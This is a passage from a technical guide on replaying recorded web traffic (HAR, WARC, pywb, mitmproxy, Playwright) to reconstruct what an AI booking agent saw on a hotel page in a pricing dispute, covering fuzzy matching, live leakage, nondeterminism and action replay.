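2. The replay system builds a lookup key from it. The key usually contains the address and the method (GET to fetch something, POST to send data), and sometimes the posted data or selected headers.
3. The system searches its index of recorded requests for that key.
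4. If it finds one entry, it returns the stored response, sometimes after altering it. If it finds several, it needs another rule to choose between them, such as the nearest time.
5. If it finds none, the result is a cache miss. Depending on its settings, the system may return an error, drop the connection, try a looser key or pass the request on to the live web.

Later requests depend on earlier responses, so one missing response can trigger requests that the original session never made. In *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests*, Garg, Jayanetti and colleagues (2022) describe an archived radio station page where this happens. When a cover image is missing, the page's error handler requests it from a second address, where it is missing too. An older copy of the same station's page repeated its failed requests more than 1,000 times a minute, because Chrome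 caches images it has received but not "404 Not Found" responses. One visitor's browser sent over 4.3 million such requests in almost four days, with no sign of them on the screen.

Garg and colleagues stopped the repeated requests by adding a header that makes the browser cache the 404 for a while. An investigator can also count each missing address once instead of counting every failed request. Otherwise, repeated failures from a broken slideshow may fill the log and hide a more important one, such as the missing response with the cancellation deadline.

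### Proxy replay and rewriting replay

In proxy replay, the browser sends all its traffic through the replay program, much as it does with a recording proxy. The address bar still shows hotel.example, and the page's scripts find the original addresses. The browser must also accept the program's certificate; pywb's *Configuring the Web Archive* explains how to install it.

An unchanged address can't include a date, so the investigator has to choose the recording and the time separately. If no time is set, pywb serves the latest capture. If a collection contains the room page from both March and June, that default would serve the wrong one. pywb also inserts a banner into replayed pages, but one setting turns off all its changes to the content.

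Rewriting replay needs no special browser settings, because the archive is an ordinary website with the old pages inside it. The Wayback Machine works this way, and so does pywb by default. The archive changes each address so that it leads back to the archive:

```
Original   https://hotel.example/rooms/214
Rewritten  http://localhost:8080/dispute/20260303140631mp_/https://hotel.example/rooms/214
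```

The added part names the archive, the collection and the time. The letters "mp_" mark the main page, and other codes mark scripts or style sheets. According to pywb's *Rewriter*, pywb changes addresses this way in HTML, style sheets and HTTP headers. It does not do so in scripts, which often assemble an address only as they run. Instead, it wraps each script in code that supplies substitutes for browser objects such as the page's location. A program called wombat.js then handles the script's requests inside the browser.

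ReplayWeb.page, a viewer for recordings, also serves the recorded responses from inside the browser. Its engine, Webrecorder's *wabac.js*, runs as a service worker and answers the page's requests from the recording.

Rewriting is convenient when the customer wants to show the page to the hotel's lawyer, who can just open a link. Proxy replay is better for the investigation itself because it leaves fewer alterations to explain. If only a rewriting archive is available, pywb can return a response's original content when the address includes "id_", although some headers may still be renamed. The investigator can compare that version with what the replayed page displays.

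### Playwright's rules for HAR files

Playwright can replay a HAR file by intercepting requests before they reach the network. Developers use this to test a page without contacting its server, and Playwright's *Mock APIs* gives strict rules for the matching:

- The address and the method must match exactly.
- For a POST request, the posted data must match exactly too.
- If several recorded entries match, Playwright picks the one with the most matching headers.
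- If the entry is a redirect, Playwright follows it automatically.

If nothing matches, the notFound setting determines what happens. The default, "abort", makes the request fail, as a test in Playwright's *browsercontext har.spec* confirms. With the other option, "fallback", any other handlers the test program has set up for the address run first, and if none of them deals with the request, Playwright sends it to the live server, according to Playwright's *Route*. Microsoft's *_har_router.py*, part of the Python version's code, handles an error during the lookup the same way as a missing match. An investigator should keep the default, because with "fallback" a problem in the HAR file could bring live content into the replay.

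The "abort" setting does not cover requests that a service worker has intercepted. Playwright does not serve these requests from the HAR file, according to RubyDoc.info's *Method*, the documentation of the Ruby version. The documented remedy is to set serviceWorkers to "block", since the service worker might otherwise fetch the content from the live web.

A URL pattern can also leave part of a page to load from the live server. In Playwright's example, the HAR file supplies only a list of fruits, and the rest of the page loads from its usual server. This is useful in a test, but if the investigator copied the example and changed the pattern to match the hotel's terms, the replay would insert the March terms into the June page.

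The header rule cannot always separate two recorded responses. Suppose the agent opened the room list as a guest and again after logging in, and the hotel gave members a lower price. If both requests had the same address, the cookie might be the only useful difference between them. But Playwright's *Network* says that the browser attaches the Cookie header after the routing code has run, so that code can't rely on seeing it. The published rules also don't mention time or order, which would be the natural way to choose between responses when identical requests got different answers during the session.

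Investigators should work on a copy of the HAR file. Playwright has an "update" option that fetches live content and writes it into the file instead of serving the recorded responses. Someone who left it on by mistake during a replay could overwrite the original recording.

### A miss, a hit and a wrong price

Suppose that at step 8 of the hotel session, just before it opened the room page, the agent looked at the list of free rooms. To fill the list, a script sent the hotel's number, the dates, a session identifier and the time in milliseconds. The script draws the identifier at random whenever the page loads. In June the investigator loads the same page from the recording, and the script sends its request again:

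```
March  GET /api/rooms?from=2026-07-10&hotel=17&nights=2&sid=k7f2&t=1772546755310
June   GET /api/rooms?from=2026-07-10&hotel=17&nights=2&sid=p9x4&t=1781518805117
```

The hotel and the dates match, but "sid" and "t" don't, so an exact comparison finds no recorded response and the list stays empty. Both are volatile parameters, which change on every visit. If the hotel's server had written the identifier into the March HTML, the identifier would have matched, because the replayed HTML would still contain it.

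To fix the miss, the investigator adds a rule that removes "sid" and "t" before the system builds its key. Both requests then have the same key, and the system returns the March response, with room 214 at 142 euros:

```
GET /api/rooms?from=2026-07-10&hotel=17&nights=2
```

mitmproxy's *Options* describes a setting for this that lists the parameters to ignore. pywb's *Fuzzy Match Rules* (2014) gives an example that does the same with a timestamp, but pywb's simpler notation lists the parameters that must match and ignores the rest. For the hotel, that list would be "from", "hotel" and "nights".

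For an investigation, listing the parameters to ignore is safer than listing those that must match. If someone leaves a volatile parameter off the ignore list, the lookup misses and they notice the empty page, whereas leaving a meaningful parameter off the match list produces a page that looks fine but may be wrong.

Suppose the investigator writes the second kind of rule and lists only "hotel". Every miss on the room list disappears. The investigator then picks 17 July in the page's calendar to see what the room would have cost a week later. The agent never searched for that date, so the right result is a miss. But the loose rule matches the request to the response for 10 July, so the page displays 142 euros for a stay from 17 to 19 July. In March the hotel might have charged 190 euros for those nights or had no room at all.

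The loose rule can also make the replay show the wrong price for the dates the agent booked. If the agent had first looked at 3 July, when the room cost 119 euros, the recording would contain two responses for hotel 17. According to pywb's wiki, an inexact search returns the first matching line of the index. Since 3 July sorts before 10 July, the replay would show 119 euros for the stay that cost 142, and the customer would seem to have paid 23 euros too much.

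A mitmproxy user described this kind of mistake in a forum thread, *Server replay with POST*. The user had recorded several POST requests to the same address with different data, and an exact comparison matched none of them. When the user told mitmproxy to ignore the posted data, every request got the first recorded response. A booking site that posts its dates would show the wrong price in the same way. mitmproxy can ignore individual fields instead of all the posted data, but only if the page sends the data in one of the usual formats for web forms.

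Many scripts send JSON, which that option doesn't cover. A developer using the name shuckster reported a case where each JSON request contained an identifier with a random prefix, so Playwright treated every request as new and could not replay the HAR file. Random values can also be part of the host name. WS-DL's *Paper Summary* (2025), by a web archiving group at Old Dominion University, describes an advertisement whose script put a random value in the subdomain, so the replay looked for a server name that the recording didn't contain.

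A matching rule can ignore nearly every parameter in a request and still return the right response if the one it keeps determines that response. zimscraperlib, a library for packing websites into files for offline reading, reduces a long YouTube request to little more than the video's ID. That is enough to find the video, but a hotel's ID is not enough to find the price of a room.

### Finding volatile parameters automatically

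Writing rules by hand takes time, because someone has to study the traffic of every site. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, automated the work at Apple in order to train browser agents on recorded copies of thousands of websites. Their method has five stages:

1. An AI agent uses the live site while Playwright records all the traffic, with no parameters removed.
2. The system plays the session back from the recording, and the cache misses show which requests have changed.
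3. It compares each missed request with the most similar recorded ones to find the parameters that differ.
4. From these reports it generates rules for the site. It also makes up responses for requests that the page doesn't really need, such as those that send visitor statistics.
5. It plays the session back again with the network completely cut off. The researchers keep the recording for training only if the agent can complete its task.

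The rules cover headers and posted data as well as addresses. If a request still has no match, the system tries progressively looser rules. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a narrow, partial view of each site and can't reflect later updates.

The comparison in the third stage finds parameters that changed, but some of these still matter. Many hotel sites fill in tonight's date when a visitor first opens them, so a recording from March would contain "from=2026-03-03" and a playback in June would request "from=2026-06-15". The date changes like the timestamp does, but removing it would make price requests for different nights indistinguishable.

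While the session is being recorded, an operator can test whether the parameter "t" affects the response by sending the same request twice within a few seconds and changing only "t". If the responses are identical, it probably doesn't. This test is safe only for requests that read data, not for bookings. By June it is too late for the test, because the hotel's prices may have changed for other reasons.

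### Why every inexact match belongs in the log

A stored response that nearly matches the request is often good enough for training. An agent that picks 17 July and receives the price for 10 July still gets practice with a calendar, and it may complete its task. If it does, the final playback would accept the recording despite the wrong price, because it tests only whether the page works from stored responses with the network cut and whether the agent succeeds.

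In the hotel dispute, the price and the terms are the facts in question. A screenshot of the replay with 142 euros beside 17 July looks just as authentic as one with the right dates, and nothing on it indicates that the system used a substitute. The investigator needs a log entry for every inexact match, which could look like this:

```
{"step": 8, "result": "inexact", "rule": "rooms-1",
 "requested": "/api/rooms?from=2026-07-10&hotel=17&nights=2&sid=p9x4&t=1781518805117",
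 "served":    "/api/rooms?from=2026-07-10&hotel=17&nights=2&sid=k7f2&t=1772546755310",
 "ignored": ["sid", "t"]}
```

The hotel can check from this entry that only the session identifier and the time differed. Under the loose rule, the list of ignored parameters would also have included "from", and anyone reading it would have seen the problem. The log should mark made-up responses separately, because the hotel never sent them in any form.

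pywb already does part of this. It tries an exact lookup first and searches for an inexact match only if that fails. It marks each inexact result with "is_fuzzy", and the allowFuzzy parameter can turn off the inexact search. But the mark doesn't record which URL parameters differed, so the investigator has to compare the requested and recorded addresses. pywb also allows a general rule for sites without rules of their own. For most file types, and for requests other than a simple GET, this rule can accept a recorded address that differs anywhere after the question mark. Investigators can therefore get inexact matches even if they have written no rules.

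Sometimes pywb alters a response to make an inexact match work. In an older technique called JSONP, the server wraps its data in a call to a function named in the request. If the June request names jQuery123 and the March response calls jQuery456, pywb changes the name in the response to jQuery123 and leaves the data unchanged.

The matching code can also have bugs. Rollin (2016), in *Record/replay*, reported one in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. Its inexact search was supposed to consider only recorded addresses on the same server, but a reversed test extended the search range to the end of the whole collection. The developers fixed the bug. A log of both the requested address and the recorded one it was matched to would let an investigator catch such an error without knowing about the bug in advance.

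Before the replay, the investigator can check a rule against the recording by applying it to every recorded request, grouping the requests that get the same key, and comparing the payload digests of their responses. Different digests within a group are a warning. Under the loose rule, the searches for 3 July and 10 July would produce such a group. Some warnings will be harmless, for instance when a response contains the current time. The check also cannot reveal a problem with 17 July, because the recording contains no request for that date.

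It also helps to run the replay twice, first with exact matching only and then with the rules that allow inexact matches. If the label "free cancellation" appears in the first run, no inexact match produced it. If it appears only in the second, the investigator should trace it to a particular response and list the parameters that the rule ignored.

### Live leakage

A replayed page can also fetch content from today's web, which archivists call live leakage. Suppose no recorded response matches the request for the cancellation terms, and the replay system forwards the request to the hotel's server. The page then shows the layout, photographs and price from March, but the label reads "non-refundable", which is the rule in June. The page would then support the hotel's case with a label from a server the hotel controls.

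By default, mitmproxy passes unrecorded requests on to the live site. In another thread on its forum, *Block or fail all requests not in the replay?*, a user noticed that recorded addresses replayed well but Google and other unrecorded sites still loaded normally. The user wanted to be sure a test could never touch a production system, and settled on an option that makes unmatched requests fail.

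Several of mitmproxy's other defaults also suit testing better than an investigation:

| What the setting controls | Default | Better choice for the hotel page |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without a recorded response | forward them to the live server | make them fail, or answer 404 |
| Recorded responses after their first use | remove them | keep them, so that reloading the page works |
| Dates and cookie expiry times in responses | shift them to the present | leave them as recorded |
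| Connection to the original server | open it early | put it off as long as possible |

Together, the first two defaults can cause a leak. When the investigator reloads the page, mitmproxy has already used up the recorded response, finds no other and forwards the request to the hotel. Removing used responses does help within a single run, because two identical requests can each receive their own recorded response instead of the same one twice.

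mitmproxy's *Features* explains that the third default adjusts dates because a cookie that was valid during the recording might have expired by the replay, and the page may then behave differently. If the investigator needs this adjustment to make the page work, any dates quoted in a report should come from the recording, not the replay.

Leaks can come from a packaged viewer too. In *Redirect uncrawled links to duplicate crawled links*, a thread on Webrecorder's forum, a user posted the settings from a replay page but was not familiar with their syntax. The settings included three rules for inexact matching and turned on an option called liveRedirectOnNotFound. Its name suggests that the viewer sends visitors to the live site when the recording lacks a page. Someone who receives such a package from the other side in a dispute should read its settings before opening any pages.

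A public archive may fetch live material on its own servers, which the investigator can't prevent by changing browser settings. Garg and colleagues observed that the Wayback Machine tries to fill gaps during replay by requesting missing files from the live web and archiving them. This helps ordinary visitors, but a page captured in March may then contain a file captured in June.

### Attacks on archived pages, and network isolation

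Attackers can exploit these weaknesses. Aturban and colleagues summarise work by Lerner and colleagues and by Berlin, who found vulnerabilities in the Wayback Machine that let an attacker change what a visitor sees on an archived page. If an archived script still loads a file from the live web, whoever owns that address today can change the file without breaking into the archive. For example, an advertising company that supplied a script in March may have closed by June, and anyone could then buy its domain. If a file is missing from the archive, an attacker may be able to publish a replacement and have the archive collect it.

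Browsers normally stop a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. Rewriting replay can weaken this protection because it serves every site under the archive's own address, so an archived advertisement may be able to alter the hotel page around it. The recommended pywb setup shows the archived page inside a frame, because a malicious page could otherwise tamper with the banner that identifies it as archived. In proxy replay, each site keeps its own address, so the browser's usual protections still apply.

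Aturban and colleagues also mention a list of threats that Cushman and Kreymer compiled in 2017, which includes taking over a user's account through an archived page. An investigator should therefore open recordings in a fresh browser profile with no logins.

The most reliable protection against live leakage is to run the browser and the replay program on a machine without an internet connection, such as a virtual machine with its network adapter turned off. Settings inside the replay program are less reliable because they affect only the traffic that passes through it. According to mitmproxy's manual, a page could get around one of mitmproxy's blocking rules by switching to a protocol other than HTTP.

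On an isolated machine, an attempted leak causes an error that the investigator can find in the browser's network log, even if the request never reached the replay program. The page may look worse. For example, the panel with the cancellation deadline may stay blank, whereas on a connected machine it might have displayed the deadline from June. If the panel is blank, the investigator can search the WARC file to find out whether the recording lacks the response or the matching rules failed to find it.

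## Checking that the replayed page behaves as the original did

Even if the investigator's machine is offline and every request gets its own recorded response, the replayed room page can differ from the one the agent saw. The responses all come from one session, so the page doesn't mix files from different dates, but its scripts run again in June and take some of their information from the browser and the computer.

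### Why the same responses can give a different page

In the hotel case, the most dangerous difference is the clock. The script that turned the rule "FC-48" into a label might work like this:

```
deadline = arrival - 48 hours
if now is before the deadline:  label = "free cancellation"
otherwise:                      label = "non-refundable"
```

For a stay that begins on 10 July, the cancellation deadline is 8 July, so a replay in June still shows "free cancellation". If the hotel's lawyer replays the same recording in August, the page's script reads the August date and writes "non-refundable", even though the replay used only data recorded in March and its log shows no cache miss.

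Scripts also use random numbers, for example to divide visitors into groups that get different versions of a page. If the hotel was testing two layouts in March, one with the terms beside the price and one with the terms behind a link, the replay could show a different layout from the one the agent got. Sites often store a visitor's group in a cookie, but the fresh browser profile that protects the investigator doesn't have that cookie.

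The order and speed of responses matter when two of them change the same part of the page. For example, one script may fill in the hotel's general terms and another the members' terms, with the later response overwriting the earlier one. In March the members' terms arrived last and stayed on the page. During a replay both responses load from disk within milliseconds, and their order may reverse.

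Window size, language and device type can change which files a page requests. *Jawa* (Goel, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) loaded stored copies of 3,000 pages from 300 sites three times, identifying as a desktop browser, then an iPhone 6, then the same desktop browser again. On the phone, 72% of the pages requested at least one address that differed from the first load. On the second desktop load, 52% did, and only the clock, random numbers and performance timings could explain those differences. Looser request matching resolved almost all the differences between the two desktop loads. It left more unresolved on the phone, because pages often load different files there. *The New York Times*, for example, fetched a video player script only on mobile devices.

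Some scripts also need a live server to respond to new requests. Garg and colleagues describe an archived sports page that keeps requesting live scores and gets only errors, because the score feed required authorisation and the archive could not capture it. A hotel page might similarly wait for a bot check before displaying any prices.

### When the browser has changed

Browsers change too, so a replay in a newer one can fail even if the recording is complete. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mixed content, meaning files that a secure page loads over an insecure connection. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, ran scripts loaded this way until 2015 and has blocked them since.

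A 2024 browser refuses to load some of the scripts on pages from 2010, even though the archive may hold every script. A researcher who replays the pages in that browser will therefore count too few script requests and too many failed ones. It would look as if users in 2010 had met far more blocked content than they did.

The hotel page will probably run in June's browser much as it did in March's, because three months is a short time for changes of this size. A page is more likely to run differently if the dispute reaches court several years later. Hantke and colleagues add that the operating system, the language settings, and whether the browser runs with a visible window can also alter the result.

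### Comparing WARC, HAR and .web on the same visits

Hantke and colleagues measured how far replayed pages depart from the originals. They built WebREC, the modified Chromium that writes .web files. Each file is a bundle of three parts: a screenshot, a HAR file, and a graph of which script did what to which part of the page. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took the 10,000 most popular sites in a list from December 2023 and opened each one in WebREC.
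2. They passed the traffic through mitmproxy's command-line version and then through warcprox, so that HAR, WARC and .web all recorded the same visit.
3. A script that they added to every page counted calls to two families of browser functions. One family reads and changes a page's styling, and the other passes messages between parts of a page. These counts served as the baseline.
4. They replayed the HAR files with mitmproxy and the WARC files with pywb, in the same browser, and counted again.

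Of 8,479 successful visits, 272 failed to replay from HAR and 75 from WARC. Some visits failed in both formats, so 8,150 sites remained. The original visits produced 15,775,881 function calls, which the researchers grouped into 42,179 counts, each recording how often one site called one function. A replay matched a count only if it produced exactly the same number of calls.

| Compared with the original visit | .web | HAR replay | WARC replay |
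|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of calls | 39,098 (92.7%) | 22,688 (53.8%) | 22,645 (53.7%) |
| More calls | 2,918 (6.9%) | 1,934 (4.6%) | 1,725 (4.1%) |
| Fewer calls | 163 (0.4%) | 17,557 (41.6%) | 17,809 (42.2%) |
| Average difference across sites | 0.7% | 13.9% | 13.3% |

The percentages in the first three rows are calculated from the counts because the paper is inconsistent in two places. It gives the number of matches for .web as 39,098 in the text but 39,603 in a table, and only 39,098 makes the column add up to 42,179. It also gives 37% for the HAR replays with fewer calls, but the counts give 41.6%.

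Only about 54% of the function call counts matched on replay, but the average difference was about 13%. A count is a mismatch whether the function ran 999 times instead of 1,000 or never ran at all, so the average difference gives a better idea of how much activity was missing.

HAR and WARC gave almost equal results, although different programs replayed them, so the choice of format probably matters less here than running the scripts again. Replays mostly did less than the original pages. Sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection tended to make fewer calls when replayed, and an archived Google advertisement showed a static logo where the live one had loaded an advertisement after a few seconds. Some replays made more calls than the original, which the researchers attribute to the missing network delay, because without it some repeating calls start earlier.

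The 0.7% for .web comes from comparing WebREC's log of a visit with the added script's log of the same visit. Nothing ran again, so close agreement was expected. Most of the differences were calls that WebREC could detect and the added script could not. A .web bundle is therefore a very good record of what scripts did in March, but the investigator cannot click in it to open a panel that the agent left closed.

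The experiment covered only page loads without clicks or typing, and only two of many families of functions. The recordings and replays used the same browser, so the 13% doesn't include the effect of browser changes, and a replay years later could do worse. The procedure had no step to fix the clock or the random numbers, and a replay that fixed them might do better.

A second experiment in the paper shows how much the result depends on what is counted. The researchers looked for sites whose scripts add inline event handlers, which are code in an element's attributes that runs on an event such as a click. They found 1,644 such sites in the original visits, 1,472 (90%) in the WARC replays, 1,368 (83%) in the HAR replays and 1,515 (92%) in the .web replays, so .web did only slightly better than WARC. Several bugs in the measuring code, which came from an earlier study, had at first produced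 a count of 6,188 sites. Anyone who writes a program to compare two versions of a page should test it on a page with known content, since its errors can be larger than those of the replay.

In a third experiment, which involved no replay, the researchers compared the requests in the .web graphs with those in the HAR files. After removing requests that didn't belong to the pages, they counted 776,229 in the graphs and 778,500 in the HAR files, a difference of 0.3%. The graphs also show which script caused a request. Of 12,564 requests to Google Tag Manager, a service that loads other scripts into a page, 5,130 came from script elements that Tag Manager itself had added. The graphs average 1.5 MB per site, against 8.2 MB for the HAR files in the same bundles.

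### Do such differences affect what the agent saw?

Differences in the number of script calls between the original page and the replay mostly don't change the text on the page. An animated advertisement may change its styling hundreds of times, whereas a script writes the label "free cancellation" once. If the advertisement fails in the replay, the number of script calls drops sharply but the label stays the same.

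Goel and colleagues provide some evidence for this with Jawa, an archiving system that discards scripts with no use in an archive, such as those for logins and visitor statistics, and code that no archived page would run. Jawa discarded 84% of the JavaScript in a corpus of one million pages. The researchers took screenshots of 3,000 pages at capture and again after reloading them from Jawa's copies. All but 54 pairs were identical to the pixel, and those 54 differed because of animations and similar variation. The researchers also tried 224 menus, tabs and other controls by hand on 150 of the pages, and all worked.

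They also looked for pages on which the clock, random numbers or timings decide which code runs. They used concolic execution, which runs a program with real values and systematically explores the branches it did not take. They found no such page in a random sample of 300, but they concede that some exist, such as one that counts down to a deadline and changes the colour of the text when little time remains. A cancellation label with a deadline belongs to the same rare type, so the sample offers the hotel's customer little reassurance.

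Replayed pages can have serious faults, many of them caused by the replay software. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, tested pywb's rewriting replay on 80,000 pages and found visible or functional faults on 15% of them. On a blog of the Smithsonian's postal museum, the images for the posts were missing even though the archive had captured them, because an error caused by the rewriting code stopped the script that loads images. After Zhu and colleagues worked with pywb's developers to fix the four most common bugs, the share of faulty pages fell to 9%, so the investigator should note which version of pywb produced a replay.

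About a third of the faulty pages, or roughly 5% of all pages tested, looked like the originals but had broken controls. A replay can therefore match the screenshot perfectly and still fail when the investigator tries to open the panel with the cancellation deadline.

In both studies the usual fault is that something fails to run or appear, so a label's absence from the replay is weak evidence that it was absent in March. A replay that shows "free cancellation" is stronger evidence that the original page showed it too, because a broken script is very unlikely to produce those words. The exception is a script that chooses between two labels, as in the clock example, where a changed condition produces a page that is wrong but looks normal.

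### Detecting faults automatically

Comparing screenshots of the original and replayed pages by program raises too many false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on their 80,000 pages, it flagged 69% of them. Counting new browser errors flagged 43%. The researchers examined samples by hand and found that at least 65% of the alarms from either method were false. Two screenshots can differ just because a page rotates its photographs, and many errors occur in scripts that have no effect on the page.

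During both the original visit and the replay, FidEx records the position and style of every visible element, as well as every change a script made to an element and the chain of function calls that led to it. It accepts an element if either its position and style or its set of changes is the same both times. A photograph can therefore differ without triggering an alarm, provided the code that rotates the photographs ran both times. Only 8–9% of FidEx's alarms were false.

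FidEx compares pages only after their timers and pending requests have run at least once. Comparing them as soon as network traffic stopped, as an existing tool does, raised false alarms to 26–27%. On a few pages, the movement began only after almost a minute.

FidEx needs its own recording from the original visit, so it can be used on the hotel page only if the operator installed it before 3 March. It slowed page collection by 5%, less than taking screenshots did. In June, the operator can still use a simpler part of the method, which is to replay the page through a proxy without rewriting it. Zhu and colleagues did this three times for each page before testing the rewriting. Of about 100,000 pages, some 17,000 failed to match the original at least once, for reasons such as incomplete capture or random behaviour. If the hotel page works through a proxy but not in a rewriting viewer, the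 fault is in the viewer. If it fails in both, the cause is probably the recording or the page itself.

Replaying the page in a second viewer can also help. Zhu and colleagues tested ReplayWeb.page on 2,000 pages and found faults on 10% of them, and 56% of ReplayWeb.page's problems did not occur in pywb, another viewer.

### Making the replay repeat the original run

The easiest remedy is to copy the agent's browser settings: window size, language, time zone, and user-agent string, which identifies the browser. Goel and colleagues imitated the Internet Archive's method by capturing pages on a desktop and loading them as a phone. On the median page 7% of requests failed, and on the worst 5% of pages at least 36% did. Both figures fell to zero with their system, Jawa, which makes the browser report the characteristics it had at the time of capture. Part of that success came from ignoring everything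 after the question mark in an address, which would be a mistake for a hotel site that puts the dates there.

The replayed page's clock should also match the original session. Web Page Replay, a Chromium tool for measuring browser performance, inserts a script that replaces the page's date and random-number functions before the page's own scripts start. For the room page, the clock should start at 14:06:31 on 3 March and keep running, because a frozen clock can stop countdowns and delayed changes.

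Web Page Replay also starts the random number generator from a fixed seed, so it produces the same sequence every time. This makes one replay resemble the next, but it reproduces the March page only if the recorder used the same seed in March. WS-DL described an advertisement whose script put a random value in the server name. With a shared seed, the script might well have requested the same name in both the recording and the replay. Seeding a live session is risky, though, because if a site uses random numbers to make session identifiers, two agents with the same seed could send the same identifier.

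The operator can avoid browser drift by keeping the exact browser build, ideally in a virtual machine that also preserves the fonts and operating system. Each version takes up several gigabytes, though many sessions can share a copy. An old browser has known security holes, so it should run only offline. Current automation tools may also be unable to control it. Hantke and colleagues note that Puppeteer, a widely used automation library, is incompatible with very old browsers.

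The most exact remedy is to log every outside input and repeat the run from that log. Developers have built this at different depths:

- Mugshot, a research system from 2010, works in JavaScript. It logs events, timers, clock readings and random values inside the page. *Dynamic Software Updates for Unmodified Browsers through Multi-Version Execution* describes a related system, Sinatra, which captures events, timers and random calls in order to move a running page to an updated browser without losing data. Both work in ordinary browsers, but the page must carry extra code, which may alter its behaviour or alert bot defences.
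- rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla, records what a whole program receives from the Linux operating system and then repeats the program's execution instruction by instruction. It lets only one thread run at a time, which slows a browser down, and it needs processor features that many rented machines don't offer.
- Replay, a commercial debugging tool, uses a modified browser that logs its exchanges with the operating system, so the agent has to run in that browser.

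With an exact repetition, the investigator could stop the run when the script wrote the label. An exact repetition is less useful for the closed panel, because the log contains only the inputs of 3 March, and nobody clicked on the panel that day. The investigator could search the browser's memory for the deadline, but they need a page replay to click on something new.

For most operators, saving the browser settings and the build with every session is the better choice because it adds almost no overhead. Deterministic recording makes sense for agents that handle large sums of money, or when an operator needs to reproduce a rare fault.

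### A check procedure for the hotel page

If a screenshot from March already shows the label, the customer needs the replay mainly for what the screenshot leaves out, such as the deadline in the panel. The customer can compare the replay with the screenshot and, if they match, place more trust in the rest of the replay.

1. **Set up the replay.** The investigator uses an offline machine, the original browser build or the nearest available one, the agent's window size and language, and a clock that starts at the time of step 9. Proxy replay is preferable, for the reasons that Zhu and colleagues' tests make clear.

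2. **Compare the page with the screenshot.** This should be the image from just before the agent clicked "Reserve". The investigator waits about a minute for late changes, then checks the room, dates, price and label, and whether the logged coordinates still fall on the same button. A count of differing pixels is of little use here. If the label is missing, the next place to look is the recorded response with the code "FC-48", and the script that translates it.

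3. **Compare the text that the agent received.** Many agents get the page's text or a simplified list of its elements along with an image, or in place of one. If the operator saved that input, a program can compare it with the replayed text line by line, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Hidden text deserves attention, because the agent may have received terms that no screenshot shows. For an agent that works from screenshots only, the saved DOM snapshot can take the place of this text.

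4. **List the cache misses and inexact matches.** For each one, the investigator notes which script made the request and whether its response could have changed the price or the terms. A percentage says little. Mughal, Bilal and Fatima (2026), in *Software Testing at the Network Layer*, recorded the traffic of 18 popular sites, one of which made 2,684 requests per page load. A miss rate of 1% on that site would mean about 27 missing responses, and any one of them could hold the terms.

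5. **Replay several times.** Mughal and colleagues visited each page three times, citing earlier studies in which identical browser setups gave different results. Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional fault. If the label changes in one run out of five on average, and the runs are independent, three runs will all look the same about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Ten runs will miss the problem 11% of the time. At least one run should use the response delays from the HAR file, and another should use today's date. If the label changes with the date, the investigator has found a clock-dependent script and must report which time each replay used.

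6. **Open the panel.** Only now does the investigator click on the link that the agent ignored, and save the result with the log of requests. If the click triggers a request without a recorded response, the panel's content is unknown.

7. **Grade the result.** Four levels are enough:

| Grade | Findings | How to use the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | agrees with the screenshot and the agent's text in every run; no relevant miss or inexact match | as good evidence of what a click on the panel would have shown |
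| Qualified | agrees on price, dates and label, but some misses or inexact matches remain unexplained | together with a list of those gaps |
| Weak | no screenshot or text to compare with, or the label varies between runs | as a guide to the recorded responses, which the investigator then reads directly |
| Failed | contradicts the screenshot or the agent's text | not as evidence of the terms, unless the investigator finds and corrects the cause |

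A replay's grade should apply to one question about one page. For example, if the photographs on a hotel's page fail to load but the script for the terms runs without errors, the replay can be strong evidence of the terms but useless as evidence of what the room looked like.

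## Re-running the agent's actions

In an action replay, a program sends the agent's logged actions to the browser again. On a recorded page that has passed the earlier checks, this tests whether the log matches the recording, for instance whether the click at (912, 640) falls on "Confirm booking". On the live site, it tests whether the same actions still work. The investigator should stop a live replay before step 12, because that click could book a second room.

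### How a logged action finds its target

An action log can identify a button in several ways, and each fails differently when the page changes.

| Target in the log | Example for step 12 | What breaks it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel position | 912, 640 | a banner, another window size, a different scroll position | wrong hit, or a click on empty space |
| CSS or XPath locator, by attribute | `#confirm` | developers rename or remove the attribute | visible failure |
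| CSS or XPath locator, by position | `//form/div[3]/button[2]` | developers add, remove or move an element | either |
| Accessible name | button named "Confirm booking" | new wording, another language | visible failure, unless another button has that name |
| Text | the words "Confirm booking" | the same, or a heading with the same words | either |

CSS and XPath are notations for finding elements in the DOM. The XPath example picks the second button in the third block of the form. An accessible name is the name a browser gives an element for screen readers, usually its visible text or a hidden label. Some agents choose from a numbered list of elements instead. If the software renumbers the elements on each page, a log that contains only "click 51" doesn't identify the clicked element without the list.

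With a visible failure, the program finds no target and stops. With a wrong hit, it acts on a different element and carries on.

Suppose the hotel's booking form offered a more expensive room in a box above the confirmation button. In March, the agent clicked "Confirm booking" at (912, 640), and "Switch to room 215" was 60 pixels above it. The investigator replays the session in a fresh browser profile without the user's cookie consent, so the page adds a 60-pixel banner at the top. The banner pushes both options down, and the logged click now lands on "Switch to room 215". The browser reports no error, because it can click at any point regardless of what is there. On the live site, this click would change the booking to a room that the agent never chose.

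A locator can produce the same kind of mistake. Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, gives the example of a test that selects "Male" on a car registration form by its position among the form's elements. If a developer removes the full-name field, "Female" moves into that position. The test clicks "Female" and continues until a later step fails because an expected warning doesn't appear. An investigator who examined only the failed step would miss the cause.

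To catch wrong hits, the program can compare the element under the coordinates with the one in the saved DOM snapshot before it clicks. If they differ, it should stop. If the log has no snapshot, the investigator can do a weaker check by comparing a small area around the click in the two screenshots.

### What web testing shows about broken scripts

Software testers have long recorded actions on a website and replayed them on later versions. Hammoudi studied 453 versions of eight open-source web applications, including the content management system Joomla. She wrote tests with Selenium IDE, which records a person's actions in the browser, and ran them on each successive version. When a test broke, she identified the cause, repaired the test if possible and let it continue. Locators, which tests use to find elements on a page, caused 73.6% of the 1,065 breakages. The conference version, by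 Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella (2016), has the same title and the same totals for versions and breakages.

| Cause of the breakage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
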